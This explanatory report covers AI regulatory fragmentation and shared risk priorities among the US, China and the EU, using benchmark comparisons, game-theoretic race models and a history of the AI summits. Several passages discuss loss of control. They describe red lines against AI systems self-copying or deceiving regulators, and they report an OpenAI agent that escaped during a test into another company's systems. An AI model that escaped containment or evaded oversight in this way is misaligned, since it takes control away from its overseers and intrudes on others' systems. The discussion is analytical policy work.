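# Regulatory fragmentation and shared AI risk priorities among the leading AI powers

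## The leading AI powers and three kinds of agreement

Regulatory fragmentation in artificial intelligence means that different jurisdictions put different, and sometimes conflicting, legal duties on the same AI model or developer. It has grown alongside a fair amount of agreement about the dangers of AI. In November 2023 the United States, China and the European Union all signed the Bletchley Declaration, issued at the first AI Safety Summit in Britain. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) describes the signatories as sharing concerns that ranged from privacy and fairness to catastrophic harm. The same governments have since written quite different rules.

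Most of the argument is about frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. A general-purpose model can write software, summarise a contract and answer a chemistry question, whereas older AI systems mostly did one job each. As AI improves, a frontier model in spring may be well behind by winter.

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), and US federal agencies have since had to write "Super Intelligence", or SI. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) explains that SI covers exactly the systems that American law already defined as artificial intelligence, including simple software that makes predictions or recommendations. The technology industry, by contrast, usually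 uses "superintelligence" to mean a hypothetical intellect beyond human ability.

### Who the leading AI powers are

Siddiqui and colleagues call the United States and China the world's two leading AI powers, and most writers on the subject would agree. How far apart the two countries are depends a good deal on the test used.

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models independently, combines the results of many tests into a single score. In early December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2, from the American company Anthropic, led with 65 points, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon had 62 each. The best Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, ranked twelfth with 47, according to *美国大模型为何再度领先？* (祁, 2026). MiniMax-M4, a newer Chinese model, also scores 47, according to Artificial Analysis' *MiniMax-M4* page.

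Six weeks earlier, the gap had looked much smaller. On 26 October, 박 (2026) reported in *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격…문샷AI·딥시크 'AA 평가' 최상위권* that Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked fourth in the world, three points behind the best American model. At the end of that month, Artificial Analysis changed its tests, adding real software engineering, scientific research tasks, harder reasoning and more questions that it keeps private. 祁 thinks the new tests are fairer because they measure whether a model can carry out long and difficult work. That may well be right, but a gap of 3 points on the old tests and 18 on the new ones cannot show that China fell behind in six weeks.

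Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one, offers a steadier series. Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) has the top American model just 2.7% ahead in March 2026, a figure that people often quote as proof that the lead has gone. The scores behind it, which The Next Web (2026) reported, were 1,503 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 1,464 for a model from the Chinese company ByteDance. These are Elo scores, the kind that chess players have. An Elo scale has no natural zero, so a percentage difference on it means very little. What carries meaning is the difference in points, *d*, from which one can work out how often the stronger side should win:

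$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

With *d* = 39, *P* is about 0.56, so voters should prefer the American model's answer about 56 times in 100. In late November the gap was again 39 points, with Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 1,527 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 at 1,488, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026). Claude Opus 4.6, the American leader eight months before, was still on that list at 1,503, so the best Chinese model had not yet caught up with it. These scores reflect voters' preferences, which are not a measure of ability.

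Other estimates of the delay are similar. On the capability index maintained by Epoch AI, a research organisation, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and found it about eight months behind, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*. This reference counts models within a year of the leaders as "at or near" the frontier, which includes the strongest Chinese models. A stricter definition that required models to be level with the leaders would include only those built by American companies, but a model eight months behind can still do most of the harm that worried governments eight months ago.

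The two industries are also structured differently. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three frontier champions in the United States and a changing group of dozens of strong developers in China.

The American lead is much larger in computing power. Training and running frontier models takes huge numbers of specialised chips. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China, including Chinese-made chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*, which counts chips by owner, gives Chinese companies just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. That figure excludes smuggled chips. Epoch AI estimates that the equivalent of 660,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips had been smuggled into China by then, roughly a third of the country's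 AI computing power. The uncertainty range is 290,000 to 1.6 million chips.

The European Union has little of either. According to Epoch AI, in May 2025 the United States had about three-quarters of the performance of the world's AI computing clusters and China had 15%, while Germany and France had marginal shares. *Relative AI Computational Power* (2026), a chart by the bank MUFG that draws on Epoch AI and the Federal Reserve, puts the EU as a whole below 5%. The EU matters because it is a rich market of some 450 million people, and its AI Act of 2024 binds any company that offers a general-purpose model there, wherever the company trained it. American and Chinese developers can avoid European law only by giving up European customers. "Leading AI powers" here therefore means the United States and China, which build most frontier models, and the EU, which is their largest regulator.

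### The harms governments have in mind

Cyberattack is the harm with the most direct evidence. A capable model can find a weakness in a piece of software and then write the code that exploits it. In July 2026 CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026). In one of the tests, ExploitBench, a model receives a software vulnerability and has to build a complete working attack from it. Kimi K3's overall score was 32.2%, while the top American models averaged 76.2%, according to *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). This gap is far wider than the one in Arena's user votes. It also means that in the summer of 2026 the models most able to attack computer systems were American.

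Officials also fear that a model could help someone with little training make a biological or chemical weapon, by guiding them through steps that used to need an expert. This risk is awkward for governments to study together. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, point out that tests for such abilities involve sensitive security information, which could leak to the other side.

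Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system, which can happen even if nobody misuses it. Chinese and Western scientists who met in Beijing in 2024 proposed "red lines" against loss of control, including AI systems copying themselves without permission or deceiving regulators. Some people in the industry share the worry. Giella reports that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, recently wrote that he could hardly imagine people keeping control of AI that improves itself without any constraint.

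Military escalation is a risk between states. Commanders who rely on AI may act before they have thought a decision through, or act on a machine's mistake, and a crisis could become a war that neither side wanted. The gravest risk is the use of nuclear weapons. In November 2024, the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should keep control over that decision.

The social harms include manipulation of voters and consumers, unfair decisions about loans or jobs, invasion of privacy, and job losses from automation. Most of these don't require a frontier model. A cheap, mediocre system used by millions of people can do a lot of damage, so a government that cares most about these harms will want rules that reach well beyond the few companies at the frontier.

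### Urgency, priorities and rules

When two governments "agree about AI risk", they may have agreed on any of three things.

The leading AI powers may agree on urgency, meaning they all think advanced AI could do serious harm soon enough that governments should act now. The Bletchley Declaration is roughly this kind of agreement. A government that signs a long list of dangers can still spend all its effort on one of them.

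Governments may agree on priorities, meaning which AI risks they rank above others. The best evidence of a government's priorities is what it funds, tests, regulates or negotiates about. Speeches are weaker evidence, since a government can easily call every risk important. By this standard, cyberattack ranks high in Washington. CAISI chose it for the joint test of Kimi K3, and it was the focus of the executive order Trump signed in June 2026 (Defense One, *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order*, 2026). Beijing's ranking is harder to read from outside. Kyle Chan told a committee of the US House of Representatives in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers want to use AI in factories, hospitals, schools and government offices, and do not aim at artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at nearly any mental task. A government with that aim has good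 reason to worry about unreliable systems in everyday use. But that is a guess from industrial policy, and Beijing could also fear artificial general intelligence without planning to build it.

Or the leading AI powers may agree on rules that specify what developers must do before and after releasing a model, who checks compliance, and what happens to developers that don't comply.

Two states can agree fully on how urgent AI risks are and which ones matter most, yet have no agreement on rules. Suppose that criminals have used AI to shut down hospitals in two imaginary neighbouring states, Arvia and Belmark. Both governments call the danger urgent, make cyberattack their top priority, and spend most of their AI safety budget on it. Arvia then passes a law that requires companies to get a licence before releasing a powerful model, and a government laboratory must test the model first. Belmark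 sets up an equally good laboratory but lets companies choose whether to submit their models.

Because of this difference, a company in Belmark can skip the test and publish its model for anyone to download, and people in Arvia can have it within the hour, whether or not it is licensed there. The difference also makes test results harder to share. In Belmark a bad result is only advice to the company, but Arvia can use it to keep the product off the market, so Belmark's companies might stop volunteering for tests if their government passed the results to Arvia. Despite the disagreement about rules, the two laboratories are looking for the same thing, and they could develop test methods together without handing over any company's results.

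There is a real case similar to this. Siddiqui and colleagues cite a 2024 comparison by Giardini and Fritz, which found that American and Chinese policy aligned on cybersecurity requirements and algorithmic discrimination but differed in method. China licensed certain AI systems, while the American approach was to prohibit particular practices. The comparison predates the second Trump administration, and both countries have changed their rules since.

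Common rules can also come about without any shared fear. Two states may adopt the same technical standard only because their companies want to sell in both markets.

### Fragmentation, variety and arbitrage

Some regulatory fragmentation is harmless. If one regulator wants a safety report in French and another wants it in English, the developer only has to pay for a translation. The dispute over the name "Super Intelligence" is a real example. The day after Trump's order, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to keep writing "artificial intelligence". The two orders contradict each other, but developers don't have to build or test models differently because of them.

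Regulatory differences matter when they change what a developer has to do with the same model. For instance, one government may require a company to publish the results of its weapons-related tests while another forbids publication on security grounds. The company cannot obey both, so it has to leave one of the markets. More often the duties are compatible but overlap, and safety staff spend their time proving the same thing in three different ways. The rules can also leave a gap, as they do between Arvia and Belmark, so that a model one state would have stopped reaches its people through the other.

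Regulatory arbitrage means that a company moves an activity to the jurisdiction with the laxest rules. Fragmentation makes this possible but not inevitable. The EU's law applies to any product sold there, so a company cannot avoid it by moving its laboratory. Frontier developers also need enormous data centres, and one country has 72% of recent computing power, so they have few places to move. Arbitrage is easier for a small company that adapts another developer's model, or for a company that chooses where to release a product first.

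### Coordination and collaboration

Bucknall and colleagues note that scholars have not settled on terms for how closely governments work together, and offer their own definitions. Coordination means that several parties acknowledge shared views, or agree to pursue common goals independently and in parallel. Collaboration means that they pursue shared goals jointly. Cooperation covers both. Their example of coordination is the Seoul Ministerial Statement of 2024, in which ministers from 27 countries and the EU affirmed common aims for AI but took on no joint task. Their example of collaboration is a joint testing exercise by the American and British safety institutes. A safety institute is a government-backed body that tests advanced AI models, whatever its official name, and CAISI is one.

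By these definitions, the American and Chinese presidents' understanding on nuclear weapons was coordination, because each side stated the same principle and keeps to it on its own. The test of Kimi K3 was collaboration, but between two allies examining a rival's product. It counts as joint frontier safety work, which here means testing, research, standards or incident warnings on frontier models by two or more states. Whether rivals can do such work with each other is a much harder question, and counting allies' joint projects together with rivals' will make the prospects for cooperation between rivals look better than they are.

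Rivals also have some lighter tools. One is an incident channel, an agreed line for one government to warn another of a serious AI incident, such as a model that has escaped its developer's control. It requires very little trust because each side decides what to report. A promise to limit something requires much more trust, so it usually needs verification, meaning ways for one party to check that another is keeping a commitment. The United States and the Soviet Union worked together on verification methods for nuclear arms in the Joint Verification Experiment.

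Experts from different countries can sometimes talk when their officials will not meet or have nothing they are allowed to offer. A series of these unofficial talks is called a Track II dialogue. The best-known example in this field is the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which produced the Beijing red lines. Participants have no authority to negotiate, so they can agree on urgency and even on priorities, but they cannot commit their governments to a rule.

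## Why rivals might agree that a danger is urgent and still race

Unlike Track II experts, governments have the authority to make commitments, but they often don't, even when they agree about a danger. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, offers one explanation. It shows that two states can both rush even though they fear a disaster and would prefer that neither rush.

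### The argument for agreement

The case for expecting rivals to agree rests on four premises:

- Some harm from frontier models crosses borders.
- No state can contain that harm alone.
- Each government believes this.
- Joint safeguards would cost each side less than the risk they remove.

The claim that harm crosses borders is the easiest to defend. Dangerous research has caused such harm before. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) cites genetic evidence that the influenza epidemic of 1977–78 probably began in a laboratory. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) describes a smaller case involving AI, in which an OpenAI agent reportedly escaped during a test into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. An open model from the Chinese developer Z.ai helped to contain it.

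Sceptics answer that the worst harms, such as human extinction, are speculative. The analysts interviewed for ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) disagreed about how likely such a catastrophe is. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) cites data from more than 2,700 researchers, of whom between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of a catastrophe on the scale of permanently losing control, but these are opinions and could be wrong. A better reply is that the premise doesn't depend on extinction. An AI-assisted attack on foreign hospitals also crosses a border, and a government that finds extinction far-fetched may still want help against that. But a government that doubts the worst cases will give up less in return for safeguards, which matters a great deal in the example below.

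A state trying to contain the harm alone can police its own developers but not foreign ones. Many people in Washington argue that a lead is the best protection, since the country with the strongest models can build the strongest defences. Roussel and colleagues quote a critic at the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, who wrote that a one-sided moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". ABC News reports that when Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced a slowdown in September 2026, even he warned that Chinese companies might pull ahead.

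Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that the winner of a race would gain a decisive advantage, and think the race itself would make safety research less effective. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the assumption behind racing, that advanced AI would let one state dominate the other, also implies that a race makes war between great powers more likely. A lead still gives the leader time to repair its software before weaker models can find the same flaws. Chinese models are about seven months behind on average, so the leader would have roughly that long, but the lead would not prevent its own accidents.

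Public statements offer some evidence that both governments believe in the danger. Wasil and Durgin (2024) collected examples from both countries in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*. A Chinese standards committee had told developers to be careful with models able to deceive people or copy themselves. Four American senators had passed on experts' warnings that AI could one day help someone build a biological or nuclear weapon. Wasil and Durgin looked specifically for statements that acknowledged such risks, so their collection cannot show how common these views were. Xiao reports that in June 2026 the Trump administration issued an order and a memorandum that treat AI safety as a matter of national security, and that in July Xi Jinping gave the subject one of the four main parts of a speech in Shanghai.

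A cynic could cite Trump's remark to reporters in September, "Whoever wins with AI wins" (reported by ABC News), as a sign that the race will continue despite shared concern. Xiao concedes that mistrust has grown alongside the concern, and expects early agreement mainly on misuse by terrorists and criminals, whom both governments fear. Shared concern looks like a fairly secure basis for agreement on misuse, but a much weaker one for agreement on loss of control, where neither government has yet shown how much speed it would give up.

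The bluntest objection to joint safeguards is that the rival would cheat. If that happens, "they win and you lose," says a commentator quoted in *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, who also thinks that nobody could enforce a treaty. Some safeguards survive this objection. A government that sets up an incident channel and never receives a warning, for example, has lost almost nothing. But Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) conclude in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* that a limit on development would need robust verification. Whether a rival would want to cheat depends on how the prize for winning compares with the disaster.

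### A worked example

The numbers here are illustrative and do not estimate any real risk. Suppose that Arvia and Belmark, the two imaginary neighbours, both now build frontier models. Each can restrain itself or race. A state that races alone gains 4 and the other loses 4. If both race, neither gains an advantage. A catastrophe would cost each state *L*. Its probability is 0 if both restrain themselves, 0.05 if one races and 0.08 if both do. On average, then, Arvia can expect:

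| | Belmark restrains itself | Belmark races |
|---|---|---|
| **Arvia restrains itself** | 0 | −4 − 0.05*L* |
| **Arvia races** | 4 − 0.05*L* | −0.08*L* |

If Belmark holds back, Arvia does better by racing when 4 is more than 0.05*L*, which means when *L* is below 80. If Belmark races, Arvia does better by racing too when 0.08*L* is less than 4 + 0.05*L*, which means when *L* is below about 133. Belmark faces the same choice with the roles swapped.

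| *L* | Both restrain | Race alone | Restrain alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0 | 2 | −6 | −3.2 |
| 100 | 0 | −1 | −9 | −8 |
| 150 | 0 | −3.5 | −11.5 | −12 |

At *L* = 40, each state does better by racing, whatever the other does. Racing yields 2 instead of 0 if the other state holds back, and −3.2 instead of −6 if it races. The result is a prisoner's dilemma in which both race and get −3.2 each, although both would prefer the 0 from mutual restraint. Neither can rely on the other's promise to hold back unless something enforces it, because each gains by breaking it. If a state expected a penalty of more than 2 for racing alone, such as lost trade, it would no longer gain by racing while the other held back.

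At *L* = 100, a state that races alone loses 1, so neither wants to race if the other holds back. But if the other races, a state loses 8 by racing too and 9 by holding back. Each state therefore holds back only if it expects the other to, which makes this an assurance game. With these numbers, holding back has the higher expected payoff once a state thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same.

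The heads of two AI companies have described their position in much this way. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reports that at Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get.

When *L* is above about 133, a state does better by holding back even if the other state races. The second racer adds 3 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe, and at *L* = 150 the expected loss from that added risk is greater than the loss from falling behind.

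Rivals can also play more than one game at once. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), which tests how AI models behave in such situations, treats races for capability as a prisoner's dilemma and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt, or assurance game. Two governments might well refuse to slow down and still adopt the same testing methods.

Now suppose Arvia believes that *L* is 40 and Belmark believes that it is 100. Arvia races, because at 40 racing is always the better choice. Belmark would rather hold back if Arvia did too, but it knows what Arvia believes and expects it to race, so it also races, choosing −8 over −9. Arvia could still honestly sign a declaration calling the danger urgent, since it expects to lose 3.2 from a race, almost as much as from falling behind. The two governments differ only in how bad they think a catastrophe would be, and that is enough to prevent Belmark's preferred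 outcome.

Such a difference could easily arise between real governments. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that even people who try to act responsibly are likely to disagree about what is safe. Timing also matters because, according to *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), defeat by a rival is an immediate danger while badly aligned AI is a future one. A government that heavily discounts the future will act as if *L* were small, even if its scientists say it is large.

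The example leaves out a great deal. The two states choose only once, whereas real governments choose again every year and can respond to each other's moves. The states are equally strong, and neither has companies with their own interests or an upcoming election. No third power competes with them or, like the EU, regulates their products. Racing together brings no benefit, although real AI would presumably cure some diseases and make some money. Everyone also knows the exact probabilities, which in reality are unknown. Some of these differences favour cooperation and others count against it, so the thresholds of 80 and 133 apply only to the example. But fear of the same disaster can still lead to quite different behaviour in reality, depending on how large the disaster is relative to the prize.

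### Racing to the Precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known formal model of an AI race. In it, *n* teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and *μ*, with every value equally likely, and then chooses a level of safety *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

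A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team trims its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Taking the win from a rival is worth *se*. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case it has added *ε* to the chance of disaster. The team stops trimming when the gain equals the loss:

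$$\frac{se}{\mu} = \frac{1}{n}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad s = \frac{\mu}{en}$$

with safety complete once *μ* reaches *en*. Precautions shrink as enmity or the number of teams grows. They improve as *μ* grows, because skill then counts for more and cutting corners for less.

Armstrong and colleagues solve two other cases. When each team knows only its own capability *x*, it chooses *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), so weak teams gamble most. When everyone knows everything, only the gap Δ between the top two teams matters, and the leader chooses *s* = Δ/*e*. Both formulas also stop at 1. For *μ* = 2, the model gives these chances of disaster:

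| | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two teams, *e* = 1** | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| **Two teams, *e* = 0.5** | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| **Five teams, *e* = 1** | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Lower enmity between teams makes the race safer, while extra teams usually make it more dangerous. Knowing how strong the teams are also tends to increase the danger. A team that knows only its own strength cuts corners on safety when it is weak, but a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. Once strengths are public, even a very capable leader cuts corners if it sees a rival close behind. With low enmity and low *μ*, however, public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge, and Armstrong and colleagues warn that secrecy can hinder trust. On this account, a leaderboard that puts the best Chinese model 3 points behind should worry us more than one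 that puts it 18 points behind.

### What rivals should know about each other

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the team with the highest score wins for certain. Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck. If *k* is a state's capability minus its safety, then state 1 beats state 2 with probability

$$P = \frac{e^{mk_1}}{e^{mk_1} + e^{mk_2}}$$

where *e* is now the usual mathematical constant and *m* measures how decisive a small lead is. At *m* = 0 the race is a coin toss, and as *m* grows the model approaches the original. Luck changes the result about information. In the main case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with high enmity, public knowledge is riskier than private knowledge only when *m* is above about 6. In less decisive races it is safer, because states that find themselves far apart stop competing so hard.

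The Cold War offers examples of both effects. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States rushed to build missiles. By 1961, the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Accurate public figures might have calmed that race. The satellite Sputnik, by contrast, intensified competition by proving to everyone that the Soviet Union was a close competitor, and Eisenhower then gave the American satellite programme higher priority. Emery-Xu and colleagues picked these cases to illustrate their theory, so the cases don't test it.

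Besides learning how strong the other side is, rivals can learn whether it has slowed down. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that keep adjusting their speed while safety research advances at a steady rate. A disaster becomes possible once the leading firm's technology gets ahead of safety, and it would end both firms' profits. Both firms race when the risk is low. When it is high, racing at full speed is no longer stable and the firms can pace themselves. At intermediate risk, either pattern can sustain itself, as in the assurance game. Secrecy makes pacing harder because a firm that hides its progress can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

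In *Racing to Ruin*, stopping is permanent, and each firm suspects that the other may be a fanatic that will never stop. If trust is low enough, both race until disaster strikes. At middling levels of trust, somewhat better monitoring can make matters worse, because each firm can then wait to see the other stop first. Stopping becomes attractive again only if detection is fast.

These findings conflict less than they seem to. Knowing that a rival is close behind can tempt a state to cut corners, while knowing that the rival is keeping a promise makes it safer for the state to keep its own. Arms controllers want verification to show whether promises are being kept, but an inspector who checks whether a laboratory has paused will probably also see how good its models are.

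Two recent models deal with states directly. In Abraham and colleagues' basic version, the first country to build artificial general intelligence gets *A* and the other gets *B*. A cautious country beats a hasty one with probability *x*, which is below one half, and haste by either country costs both *c*. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma when

$$(0.5 - x)(A - B) > c$$

and in a coordination game, where mutual caution is also stable, when *c* is larger. Restraint never pays against a racing rival in this model, however large *c* becomes, because one hasty country is enough to bring the whole cost. Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose repeatedly until the technology arrives. Cooperation then becomes easier if arrival in any one round is unlikely and cautious development pays well in the meantime.

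Roussel and colleagues allow one state to be ahead and, unlike Armstrong and colleagues, allow the harm from a loss of control to exceed the benefit of a safe victory. They assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. By their formulas, two equal states in a winner-takes-all race with moderate uncertainty about who would win can sustain a mutual pause once a catastrophe is about 0.8 times as bad as a safe victory is good. To pause while the other races, a state must think a catastrophe is about 2.2 times as bad. With half as much uncertainty, the thresholds rise to about 1.6 and 8.9, so confidence about the route to the technology encourages racing. Their model also includes a case that does not arise between Arvia and Belmark, in which the leader pauses out of fear and the laggard races to take advantage, so a government that is ahead has some reason to worry about how its rival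 would respond to a pause.

### Why rivals have cooperated before

Bucknall and colleagues give four reasons why rivals cooperate on strategic technology. The first is that neither can manage some risks alone, as when the United States and China agreed to fight money laundering through cryptocurrency, or reached their 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons. Second, rivals may want to prevent misunderstandings that could lead to war. The Open Skies Treaty, for example, let its members fly unarmed surveillance aircraft with standard sensors over one another's territory, and the country being overflown could inspect the aircraft first or supply its own. Third, some projects are too expensive for one country, like the International Space Station or the ITER fusion reactor. Finally, a country that is ahead may give its rival a safety technology because it will be safer itself if the rival uses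 it.

Bucknall and colleagues' example of such a gift is the permissive action link, or PAL, a coded lock that keeps a nuclear weapon from working without authorisation. Bellovin (2004) lists terrorists, enemy countries and rogue American troops among those it is meant to stop, but says the original worry was America's own allies. The United States kept nuclear weapons in Europe and wanted to be sure that nobody there could use one without its permission.

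*Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (Executive Office of the President, 1962) includes a memorandum to President Kennedy, dated 22 May 1962, with options for fitting permissive links, a type of lock, to weapons in Europe. By 6 June, his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, had outlined a crash programme to install them. The following March, the National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) made the work one of the country's most urgent projects.

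In the same years, the United States shared the basic designs of permissive action links (PALs) with the Soviet Union, its main enemy. Ding (2024) notes in *Keep your enemies safer* that the two countries cooperated on nuclear safety even during the Cold War. A Soviet officer who fired a missile without orders could have started a war that neither government wanted, so a lock on that missile protected Americans too. According to Bucknall and colleagues, sharing was possible because both sides saw the benefit and because early PALs were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive facts about the weapons.

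The United States had little reason to fear cheating, because a lock does not make a bomb more powerful. If the Soviet Union had ignored the designs, the United States would have been no worse off, so sharing them was worthwhile even without inspectors. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that, for the same reason, a state could share a method that reliably stops AI from copying or improving itself without approval, though sharing AI safety research can reveal secrets and new capabilities in a way that sharing an early PAL did not.

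In the worked example, a gift of this kind might cut the chance of catastrophe when both states race from 0.08 to 0.05. At *L* = 40, Arvia and Belmark still race, but each now loses 2 instead of 3.2. At *L* = 100, each loses 5 instead of 8 in a joint race, so holding back while the other races looks worse by comparison. Each state must now be 80% sure that the other will hold back before restraint is the better choice, up from 50%. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) similarly concludes that safer technology can lead states to take more risks. This effect is no reason to withhold safety technology when the race is going ahead anyway, but it does mean that sharing it can make mutual restraint harder to achieve.

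The United States and China have also cooperated on nuclear safety, opening a nuclear security centre outside Beijing in 2016. Rivalry has since derailed the official work, NTI (2026) reports, but experts from both countries met at the centre in July 2026 for an unofficial dialogue.

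## The AI summits and the United Nations, 2023 to 2026

Official diplomacy on AI has mostly happened in public and in large groups. Between 2023 and 2026, governments held four AI summits, in Britain, South Korea, France and India, and agreed a non-binding text at each. The United States, China and the EU all signed at Bletchley in 2023 and at New Delhi in 2026, but at each summit in between, one of the three did not sign. The Bletchley text warns of catastrophic harm, while the New Delhi text does not contain the word "risk".

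### Bletchley and Seoul

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, lists 28 states and the EU, and New Zealand joined a year later. The signatories saw "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" in the most capable models. They were most worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They also named problems of control, where models do not do what people intend, and acknowledged that the models' abilities are hard to predict because nobody fully understands them. The declaration set no rules, and the only date it set was for another meeting in 2024.

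The declaration doesn't say why any country signed it, but the reasons it was acceptable to both Washington and Beijing are fairly clear. Two days before the summit, President Biden had ordered developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government, so the declaration committed the United States to nothing it wasn't already doing. China's vice-minister of science and technology, Wu Zhaohui, told the summit that all countries have equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever their size. The declaration's passages on helping developing countries build AI capacity and on working through existing international forums fit that view. It also says that national approaches "may differ based on national circumstances". Both governments could therefore agree that the matter was urgent without endorsing each other's rules.

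On the second day, a smaller group met AI companies to discuss the testing of new models. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten states and the EU, but not China. In May 2024, the same ten states and the EU issued the leaders' declaration at the Seoul summit (UK government, 2024). The declaration added innovation and inclusivity as goals of the summits, alongside safety.

A day later, ministers from 27 states and the EU agreed on the most specific text on frontier risk that any of the four summits has produced. The AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) describes two kinds of severe risk. A model might give real help to terrorists or criminals who want chemical or biological weapons, or it might evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The ministers planned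 to identify the thresholds at which such risks would be severe without precautions, and hoped to have proposals before the next summit, in Paris. They also wanted their safety institutes to share test data and write testing guidelines together.

China did not sign, and the statement does not explain why. The reason seems to be the central role the statement gave to safety institutes. China had no official counterpart to the American and British institutes at the time, and the group that led the work on testing had excluded it from the start. By signing, Beijing would have endorsed a system that its rivals were building among themselves. Fear of discussing the risks is an unlikely reason, since Chinese officials had discussed AI with American officials in Geneva a week earlier, and a Chinese standards committee had already warned developers about some of these risks. This is an inference,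 and a missing name doesn't always mean much. Brazil and Ireland had also signed at Bletchley but are missing from the Seoul list.

### Paris and New Delhi

Governments had other priorities when they met in Paris in February 2025 for the AI Action Summit. Their *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) deals mainly with access to AI, jobs, energy use, market concentration and help for developing countries. One short paragraph covers safety. In it, the signatories praised the earlier summits and promised to keep addressing "the risks of AI to information integrity", the only risk they named. The statement does not include the thresholds that ministers had planned to prepare for this meeting.

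Fifty-seven countries signed, including China, as did the European Commission and various international bodies, charities and companies. The United States and Britain refused. Business Standard (2025), like most of the press, reported 58 countries. The official list has 58 numbered entries for states, but two of them are for Estonia.

The United States never published a formal reason for not signing. Vice-President JD Vance came closest to giving one in his speech at the summit, when he said that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off, and warned other countries against partnerships with authoritarian governments. A month-old administration with those views was unlikely to sign a text about inclusion, sustainability and market concentration. A British government spokesperson gave different reasons, saying that the statement lacked practical clarity on global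 governance and did not deal sufficiently with national security.

China conceded little by signing the statement. It required no joint testing or thresholds, and its emphasis on narrowing digital divides matched what Chinese diplomats were already asking for.

The New Delhi summit, in February 2026, was the first of the series in the Global South (Nolan, 2026). *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* gives a $200 billion boost as its headline figure for the summit (Nolan, 2026). The summit's declaration has seven themes, including skills, science, energy efficiency and wider access to computing resources (AI Impact Summit, 2026). Under another theme, "secure and trusted AI", the signatories recognised the importance of security and of "industry-led voluntary measures". The word "voluntary" occurs ten times in the fairly short document, which does not use the word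 "safety" or mention frontier models, weapons or loss of control.

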